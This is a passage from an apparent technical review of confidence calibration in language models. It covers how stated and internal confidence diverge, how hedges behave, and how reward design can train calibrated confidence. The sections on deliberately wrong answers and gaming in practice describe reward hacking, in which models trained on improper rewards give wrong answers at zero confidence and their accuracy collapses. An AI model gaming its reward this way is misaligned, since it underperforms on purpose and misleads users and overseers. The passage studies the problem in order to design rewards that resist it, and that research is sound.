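### Comparing the signals

Suppose a model's internal confidence in three answers is 40%, 50% and 60%, and it states 70%, 80% and 90%. The stated and internal figures are perfectly correlated, but each stated figure is 30 points too high relative to the internal one. If the model states 50% each time, the average gap falls to under 7 points, but the reader can no longer tell which answer the model is least sure of. Neither the correlation nor the gap shows whether the stated figures are calibrated, meaning that they match how often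 the answers are correct. Researchers therefore need to report all three measures separately.

Many faithfulness scores measure the gap. Gani and colleagues score each step of a model's reasoning as

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C is internal confidence, both between 0 and 1. They average this over the steps, then over the range of confidence the model actually uses. A high score can hide wording that carries no information. If internal confidence were spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, and every step sounded 75% sure, the average score would be 0.925. A rank correlation between D and C would expose the problem, because D never changes.

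### Weak agreement from answer to answer

The broadest comparison so far is *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, which covers 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of its ten tasks have a fixed set of answers, and the subjects range from grammar to causal reasoning and general knowledge. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the rating with the token probability of the chosen answer. The correlation, calculated separately for each combination of model, task and prompt, averaged only 0.135.

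Averages make stated and internal confidence appear more closely matched. When the researchers took the mean of each for every combination, the correlation between those means was 0.48. Much of this arose because instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to act as assistants, scored higher on both kinds of confidence than base models, which have learned only to continue text. The correlation was −0.005 among tuned models alone and 0.26 among base models. A developer who looked only at the averages could conclude that stated confidence was a usable guide to individual answers.

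The correlations are low partly because neither measure varied much. Tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1 and gave ratings near the top of the scale. If a model rates nearly everything 9 or 10, its ratings can't reflect small differences in internal confidence.

Tuning also made the ratings a worse guide to accuracy, with an average ECE of 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models. The answer-by-answer correlation was slightly higher for tuned models, at 0.172 against 0.118, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The tuned models would have seemed at least as good if judged by correlation alone.

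The evidence that agreement is higher on easier tasks is weaker. Across the eight tasks, the relationship between accuracy and agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). It became significant only when the researchers excluded a task about humorous edits of names, on which models had low accuracy but relatively high agreement.

The other two tasks called for open answers, so the researchers computed semantic entropy from five responses per question. On these tasks, tuned models usually showed stronger agreement than their base versions, and agreement was higher for trivia than for questions about a conversation.

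### One hedge, several meanings

Liu and colleagues tested how consistently seven models, including GPT-4o, used hedges across seven question-answering datasets. They measured how often answers with each hedge were correct on one set of questions, then used that rate to predict accuracy on others. On new questions from the same dataset, the calibration error averaged 8.2%, about half the 16.6% error of the numbers the models gave when asked directly for their confidence. On a different dataset, the error for hedges rose to 17.7%, and their advantage disappeared.

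Some of this instability comes from differences in difficulty. If a model gets fewer legal questions right than arithmetic ones but hedges the same way on both, each hedge will be less accurate on the legal questions. The markers' accuracy tended to rise and fall with overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. An ideal speaker would use weaker wording on the harder subject, so that each phrase always signaled the same accuracy.

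Liu and Cohan found the same problem when they used internal confidence instead of accuracy. Gemini-3.1-Pro, one of their newer models, looks better at first because it had the lowest errors of the 13 models. The average confidence behind its markers was off by 0.08 on the same task and 0.12 on a different one.

Despite those low errors, a reader could learn little about Gemini's confidence from which hedge it used. Its average confidence hardly differed from one marker to another, with a standard deviation of only about 8% of the mean. The markers' ranking by confidence also changed between datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.32, the lowest of any model. All the models were instructed to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so these results describe hedging on request, and spontaneous hedges may behave differently.

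### Confidence in the model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also measured how much a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own or the user's. The researchers gave six tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families four-option MMLU questions. They presented each option both ways and asked how confident the model was in it.

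Every model was more confident in answers presented as its own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a coherent set of confidence ratings should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the user's, and from roughly 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own. A total of 315% is an average of about 79% per option, compared with 25% for a coherent set.

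The "own" answers included options the model would never have chosen, so the experiment measures how models react to an answer's apparent source. The prompts for stated percentages also differed in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may have contributed to the effect.

The same bias appeared on maths problems, common misconceptions and open-ended questions, though some of the differences were small. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, also showed it on MMLU, with differences of 8 points for P(True), 11 for stated percentages and 22 for labels. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that models treat having produced an answer as evidence that it is correct.

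P(True) is meant to estimate a model's internal confidence, but it also changes with the prompt's framing. Anyone who uses it for a diagnosis should report how the prompt attributed the answer.

### Readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may predict what it will do next better than it predicts whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

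Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted the model's later decision with how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the rating's AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For token probabilities, this gap was only 0.015 in the four models that answered without a reasoning stage, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Token probabilities were also better at identifying right answers, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 for the ratings.

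Kumaran found evidence that noise alone does not explain the gap in models without a reasoning stage. If a rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withheld every answer rated below 60%, the rating would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. If the explanation were right, the remainder should have predicted nothing. In these models, the remainder of the verbal ratings still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64. The median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing.

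This test depends on token probabilities capturing most of what the model knows about its answer, which seems reasonable for models that answer immediately. The results for the four reasoning models are harder to interpret because these models write out a chain of thought first, and the final token captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain. Their ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of 0.16. But in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could get token probabilities, the ratings predicted correctness better than the token probabilities did.

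Kumaran also recorded Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before any mention of withholding the answer. One probe of these activations predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

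A stated 90% from such a model therefore partly reflects how likely it is to stick with its answer. This could still help a developer predict when the model will abstain, but a reader who takes it as a 90% chance of being right will often be misled.

### Reasoning models

Researchers have much more wording to examine in reasoning models, whose chains of thought may run to thousands of words. Gani and colleagues studied seven models, including some without reasoning training for comparison, on mathematics, science, law, expert general knowledge and multi-step inference puzzles. They estimated the confidence of each step from token probabilities, hidden states and agreement among samples.

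The three estimates led to different conclusions about the same text. Across whole chains of thought, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with agreement among samples. Researchers who used only one of these estimates could have concluded that the same models were fairly faithful or almost entirely unfaithful, depending on which one they chose.

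The token-based estimate is also hard to put on the same scale as the wording because it has no natural upper limit. The researchers divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. A different divisor would change the gap between confidence and wording, and therefore the faithfulness score, but the ranking of the steps would stay much the same.

Agreement among samples avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. For each step, the researchers had the model write ten continuations of the preceding text, each up to 200 tokens long, and a judge compared each one with the original. An answer could have up to 20 steps, so a single question could require 200 continuations and 40,000 tokens.

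The two models the researchers examined most closely often sounded sure on questions they could not answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 6% right, while its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68. QwQ-32B got 11% right with a decisiveness of 0.55. Their internal confidence was also high, between 0.61 and 0.82 depending on the model and the estimate, so much of the overconfidence was already present inside the models.

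Reasoning training can also produce the opposite mismatch. The researchers compared two ordinary assistants with versions that other developers had trained on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on graduate-level science questions, with the internal confidence and faithfulness estimated from hidden states:

| | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
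| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions' chains of thought contained far more hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction, which would give a reader reason to doubt the answer, but the models' internal confidence didn't fall.

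Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, found a similar pattern in individual phrases. They searched nine models' reasoning on 21,500 multiple-choice questions for phrases that predicted the probability of the final answer. In a Qwen-based version of DeepSeek-R1, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and "double check" and "make mistake" with lower confidence.

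It is less clear whether these phrases cause the confidence. When the researchers told models to avoid the five phrases most associated with confidence, calibration improved in seven of the nine models. But telling models to use such phrases also improved calibration for several, including the Qwen-based model. The instructions sometimes changed the answers too. Accuracy in a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 62% to 25% when it avoided the phrases. The changes in confidence could therefore have occurred because the instructions disrupted the models' reasoning as a whole.

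### Why models sound too sure

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Xiong and colleagues (2024), who suggest that models are overconfident because they copy the way people express confidence. If so, the problem should already appear in base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, and to some extent it does. The paper's six base models had an average ECE of 0.06 based on their token probabilities, but their ECEs ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 when they stated a percentage. These figures come from slightly different set-ups, and base models may be bad at following a request for a percentage, so the figures don't prove that the models learned overconfidence from people.

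The reasoning versions of Llama and Qwen are better evidence that models can pick up wording by imitation. Training on another model's hesitant chains of thought made their wording hesitant too, without lowering their internal confidence. Imitation can make a model sound either less or more confident than it is, depending on the text it learns from.

Training on human feedback may also make assistants overconfident. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the assistant to score well with it. Zhou and colleagues found that annotators tend to prefer answers without hedges. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

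In the paper's experiments, tuned models were less well calibrated than base models. The researchers ran each tuned model with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The average expected calibration error (ECE), measured from token probabilities, was 0.06 for base models, 0.19 for tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it, so most of the increase came from the tuning.

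But tuning usually combines supervised examples with human feedback, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The paper cites Zhu and colleagues (2023), who blame instruction tuning and synthetic data. A direct test would be to train copies of one model that differ only in whether the reward penalises hedges.

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for mechanisms inside Qwen3-4B that make confident wording the default. They broke the model's computations into features, units that each respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. They found no dedicated set of features for confident wording such as "is", but uncertain wording such as "might" depended on a small group of features. When these were too weak, the model used confident wording instead.

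They then changed the features directly. Strengthening the 20 most important uncertainty features to 2.5 times their normal level corrected the model on 32 of the 34 stories where it had been wrongly certain. Suppressing those features in stories where the model had rightly expressed uncertainty cut its success rate from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the features most associated with certainty had no effect, as expected if certainty is the default.

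Tripling the strength of the uncertainty features also made the model say "I don't know" in 30 of the 82 cases where it had wrongly committed to an answer, but corrected only one of the 241 wrongly certain numerical scores. In those 241 cases, the model gave the score of 5 an average probability of 0.95, which left little room for the features to change it. A developer who fixed a model's verbal hedges might therefore find its numerical scores as overconfident as before.

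This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. The stories also made the uncertainty obvious, whereas a model that only partly recalls a film title has to detect a gap in its own knowledge. Nor does the evidence explain how the model came to produce confident wording this way, which could be through imitation or human feedback.

### What developers ask of their models

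OpenAI describes its public Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The April 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, along with staying within bounds and giving users what they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). An update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

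A model can meet a requirement to express uncertainty without expressing it when it is actually unsure. The reasoning versions of Llama and Qwen expressed plenty of uncertainty, but it had little to do with their internal confidence. A rule to prevent this would have to tie the strength of the wording to the model's confidence or accuracy.

*SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' published guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's guidelines. Both models are now old. The averages also cover subjects as different as political manipulation and regulated advice, so a model can score well and still handle uncertainty poorly. To check how a model handles uncertainty, an auditor would need repeated samples or token probabilities as well as the responses, because a hedge reads the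 same whether or not the model is uncertain.

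## How to reward calibrated numbers and words directly

A developer can tie a model's stated confidence to its accuracy without using a listener, by training the model on questions with known answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence, a program or a second model marks the answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the model so that its confidence fits the results better.

In an early example, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans finetuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to express its confidence on maths problems. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur explain in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) that the training target for each question was the model's average accuracy on that type of problem, so an easy sum and a hard one of the same type had the same target. A scoring rule avoids this because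 it needs only a record of whether each answer was right, not a target confidence.

### Why honesty earns the most

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Used as a penalty, it gives a model that states confidence q a reward of −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then:

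average reward = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which reaches its maximum of 0 when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns −0.24 on average, while stating 30% or 90% earns −0.33. A reward whose average is highest when q equals p is called a proper scoring rule. Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so p means the share of right answers among those the model can't tell apart.

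Some sensible-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring, a model that is right 60% of the time would average a penalty of 0.48 by stating 60% and only 0.40 by stating 100%. Training on that penalty would push the model's stated confidence towards 0% or 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. The reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit. A wrong answer stated at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 4.6, and one stated at 100% gets an infinite penalty.

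### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The derivation above treats the answer as fixed, but reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely, also changes which answers the model gives. Under the plain Brier score, an honest model scores −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.24 for the answer with a 60% chance of being correct. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, which is higher. A model that did this for every question would also have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.

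Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. The honest average becomes:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The answer with a 60% chance of being correct now earns 0.36, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. The reward also favours the answer most likely to be correct, since one with a 30% chance would earn only 0.09. Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

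The same bonus does not fix the logarithmic score. An honest report on the 60% answer would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, still worse than a deliberate mistake. A bigger bonus shrinks the range of questions on which a deliberate mistake scores better than an honest answer, but no fixed bonus removes it, because the logarithmic penalty outweighs any bonus when the chance of being right is small enough.

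Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe in general. They let the reward for a right answer be any smooth function f(c) of the stated confidence c, and the reward for a wrong one be any smooth function g(c). A reward that a model cannot game has to meet three conditions:

- Higher confidence earns more on right answers and less on wrong ones.
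- Stating the true probability earns the most on average.
- An honest model's average reward rises with its chance of being right.

Plain Brier training breaks the third condition. An honest model's average reward is c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c). When the second condition holds, the slope of this expression simplifies to f(c) − g(c), so a right answer must never get a lower reward than a wrong answer at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, the difference is smallest at zero confidence, and a developer only has to check it there.

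| Reward | Right answer at 0% | Wrong answer at 0% | When gaming pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −1 | 0 | Chance of being right below 100% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Correctness + twice the Brier penalty | −1 | 0 | Chance below 50% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | Minus infinity | 0 | Chance below about 65% |
| Correctness alone | 1 | 0 | Never, but it doesn't reward honest confidence |

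Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold stated in the quiz. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, for instance, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model needs three right answers to offset each wrong one.

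Stating a confidence of 60% is then like answering every quiz with a threshold below 60% and abstaining from the rest. Adding up the scores over all thresholds, with any positive weights that keep the total finite, gives a reward whose expected value a model can't raise by misstating its confidence. If the weight at threshold t is 2(1 − t), the total equals the RLCR reward.

### Gaming in practice

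Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with each kind of reward. The table shows its accuracy on two datasets. HotpotQA-Modified has questions that require combining facts from several passages, with two passages removed at random. DeepMath is a set of maths problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
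| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

Doubling the Brier penalty cut HotpotQA-Modified accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might welcome that reply on a hopeless question, but under the logarithmic reward, giving up is the best policy even when the model has an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

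A model doesn't always game its reward when it has an incentive to. On BigMath, another maths dataset, doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. A logarithmic term scaled down to about a fifth of its size caused no visible gaming on any of the four datasets.

Damani and colleagues found the same contrast. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, the model gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic reward did not collapse and scored 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward.

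Training with the plain Brier score as the reward cut accuracy to 0%, with an ECE of 0, even when it began from a model that had already learned to answer accurately. Damani and colleagues prevented this by applying the calibration reward only to the text after the answer, which kept accuracy at 62.0% and brought ECE down to 0.08. The AUROC was only 0.53, though, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right overall but not which of its answers were more likely to be wrong.

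Rewards that cannot be gamed still differ in how they penalize overstated and understated confidence. Under the Brier score, overstating or understating a 60% chance by 20 points lowers the average reward by 0.04. Another reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated probability of being right. With this reward, the same overstatement lowers the average by 0.077 and the same understatement by 0.038, which might suit a developer who is more worried about readers accepting wrong answers than rejecting right ones.

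Across most of the models and datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily made the model less overconfident. However, the alternative reward also cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though it meets all three conditions. The conditions describe which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

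### Training only the confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to the stated number and leave the answer out of the reward. The model answers a question, then writes "Confidence:" and a percentage. At that point it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 100, and training uses all of these probabilities instead of just the number the model happens to write. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

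loss = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

where wᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model puts 70% of its probability on "90" and 30% on "20". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.579, and moving probability from "90" to "20" reduces it. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance, so a model that is right two thirds of the time should say 67%.

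The loss treats the answer as fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing a worse one. Accuracy could still change as a side effect, since the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence number.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one response per question. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets covering trivia, school maths, multi-step inference and common misconceptions.

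| | ECE on HotpotQA, before → after | Average ECE, five datasets | Average AUROC, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

The method worked much better on some models than on others. Qwen's confidence was still 42 points off on the dataset it had trained on, and its ECE on school maths did not change. The gain in AUROC was more even across the three models. This gain is useful because a system can send a model's low-confidence answers to a stronger model. When the researchers used Llama's confidence to choose which HotpotQA answers GPT-4o would redo, ConfTuner's scores led to accuracy up to 9.3% higher than the original model's scores did with the same number of answers redone.

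### Rewarding the answer and the number together

RLCR trains a model to write out its reasoning, give an answer, discuss what could be wrong with it, and state a confidence between 0 and 1, all in a single response. For each question, Damani and colleagues sampled 32 such responses from Qwen2.5-7B, scored them, and trained the model to make those that scored above the group's average more likely.

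One version trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some missing one or both of the passages needed to answer them. Another trained on 15,000 maths problems. The researchers compared each with a model trained on correctness alone.

| | Accuracy, same subject | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
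| HotpotQA: correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness alone | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error on the subject used for training and lowered accuracy there by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 to 25 points on average, so a reader could not take a "70%" literally. Training on correctness alone made calibration on those datasets worse than before training.

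Correctness-only training doesn't require the model to state its confidence, so it is easy to beat. The researchers also compared RLCR with a stronger baseline, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, this classifier had an ECE of 0.07, close to RLCR's 0.03. On the maths datasets, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on unfamiliar datasets, and it needs only one model.

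The improvement came mainly from the reward, though the written discussion of doubts helped. Without that discussion, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model to discuss its doubts lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The size of the gain depends on the model. RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which equals the RLCR reward. In their experiments, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

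Averages over several datasets can also hide lucky matches between confidence and accuracy. The model trained on HotpotQA with a reward only for correctness gave 85% to 100% confidence on everything. This made it look well calibrated on a test of common sense, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

A reader who gets one answer and a percentage doesn't learn which other answers are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, a model might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward counts the right answers in the list and subtracts the average Brier penalty.

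On a medical dataset, a list of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so someone who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off with the list.

### From numbers to words

The simplest way to reward words is to give the model one warning phrase and a higher reward for using it at the right time. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it.

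With these rewards, a model whose chance of being right is p earns 3.5p on average if it uses the marker and 7p − 2 if it leaves it out. Using the marker therefore earns more when p is below about 57%. A developer could raise or lower this threshold for warning readers by changing the four rewards.

After training, the marker accompanied 59% of wrong answers across six factual datasets, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain may just reflect that the model had also learned to finish with a properly formatted answer. It did so 59% of the time before training and almost always afterwards.

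A single marker can't distinguish a slight doubt from a wild guess. To teach models graded hedges, researchers have mostly used supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In 2022, Mielke and colleagues used one model to estimate the chance that an answer was right and another to add a suitable phrase. Chaudhry and colleagues instead trained a single model to write both the answer and the hedge.

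The researchers built the examples from the model's own answers. Gemini 1.0 gave four answers to each training question, and they measured its confidence in each answer with P(True), the probability the model assigned to the answer being true. They corrected these scores using 1,000 to 2,000 questions with known answers, fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy the model achieved at that score. They then replaced each corrected score with a phrase from a survey of how people interpret probability words. A score between 75% and 86% became "likely" or "very good chance", and one between 18% and 39% became "unlikely" or "I doubt".

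Because of the correction, the hedges are meant to match the model's accuracy rather than its raw internal confidence. They also depend on P(True) being informative. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scores were too poorly calibrated even after correction, so the researchers left the dataset out of the training.

Chaudhry and colleagues tried placing the hedge before the answer ("Unlikely: *Batman Returns*"), after it ("*Batman Returns*. Unlikely") and inside it ("It's unlikely to be *Batman Returns*"). On new trivia questions, hedges after the answer were the best calibrated. The researchers suggest that a hedge written first influences which answer follows, while one written last can only describe an answer already given. The most natural place for a hedge in conversation may not be the easiest one to train.

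The test converted each phrase back into a number using the same table that produced the training examples, so it shows that the models learned to use the phrases as the table prescribes. But readers who take "likely" to mean 60% would find the same answers badly calibrated.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human? (2025)* describes a similar method that estimates confidence from repeated answers. The model answers each question ten times, and how much the answers differ in meaning determines which of five confidence levels the question gets. Each level has its own set of hedged sentences. The training set pairs each of 200 questions with 40 such responses. If the model makes the same mistake all ten times, this method will teach it to state the mistake confidently.

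### Rewarding a model for judging its own faithfulness

Another weakness of imitation is that ordinary supervised training has no built-in way to treat "likely" as a smaller error than "impossible" when the example says "almost certain". A reward can reflect the size of the error, which is one reason Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) chose reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They aim to make the confidence a model expresses faithful to its internal confidence.

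The model writes a response with a confidence score after each sentence. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how consistently it makes the same claim in other samples, and they reward scores close to this estimate. A model could maximize this faithfulness reward by always answering "Unknown" with 100% confidence, because its answers would be perfectly consistent. The full reward also counts correctness, calibration and format.

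The metacognitive part, which concerns the model's knowledge of its own performance, comes next. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and training compares the prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose three of four scores are faithful, so the actual share is 0.75, and the model predicts 0.25. Then Z is 0.75. If a response is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the credit for its faithfulness by 1 + Z, which is 1.75 here and would be 2 for a perfect prediction. Less faithful responses don't get this boost, so a model can't make up for poor scores by predicting that they are poor.

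This stage trains only the numbers. A separate language model then rewrites the response, choosing hedges that fit each sentence's score and the intended audience. A developer can change the style of hedging without retraining, but how faithful the final wording is also depends on the rewriting model.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained on a single dataset and tested on ten tasks. They report that the feedback improved results over ordinary reinforcement learning by 63% in the best case, without lowering accuracy. In a human evaluation, the rewritten responses beat the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average for the variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability of their hedges. Those ratings measure how good the hedging seemed, not whether readers ended up with the right degree of belief.

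### A calibrated number in a confident answer

These methods all score a number, a marker or a hedge, but none scores how convincing the rest of the text sounds. Under RLCR, "*Batman Returns*. Confidence: 30%" earns the same reward as the invented cinema story followed by "Confidence: 30%". A long, assured explanation can leave readers more than 60% sure even if a well-calibrated "60%" follows it.

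In a test close to this problem, Li and colleagues asked the Llama model they had trained on percentages to express its uncertainty in its answer without giving a number, and had GPT-4o estimate how confident each response sounded. Average ECE over the five datasets was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the original model's wording and 0.11 for the trained model's percentages. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68. Training on numbers therefore carried over to words to some extent, though ECE got worse on one dataset, StrategyQA (from 0.11 to 0.17).

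The paper calls these responses implicit expressions of confidence, but its examples are ordinary hedges, such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". The prompt asked for these hedges, and a model judged the responses. The result does not show how confident an answer sounds when its tone or detail conflicts with its hedge.

Guo and colleagues report using a judge model to sort wrong answers into two kinds of error based on the reasoning behind them, with instructions to ignore the final confidence score. The kind they associate with overconfidence fell from 92% of errors to 35% after training. But the paper also defines the two kinds by whether the stated confidence is above 50%, and it is unclear which definition produced the figures. The drop therefore may not show that the reasoning text itself became less assured.

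A more direct test would remove the number or hedge from each response and compare how confident the remaining text sounds in right and wrong answers. If it sounded equally confident in both, the training would have calibrated only the number or hedge. The reward has to depend on how someone reacts to the whole answer if training is to change the rest of the text too. LACIE does this by ranking answers according to a simulated listener's decisions, and another option is to score the forecasts that readers make.

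## How to train a model against a simulated listener

LACIE (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence) trains a model on a listener's decisions about its answers. During training, the listener is a second language model that accepts or rejects each answer. It judges the whole text, so the model can be penalized as much for attaching a story about the cinema to a wrong answer as for a misplaced "certainly".

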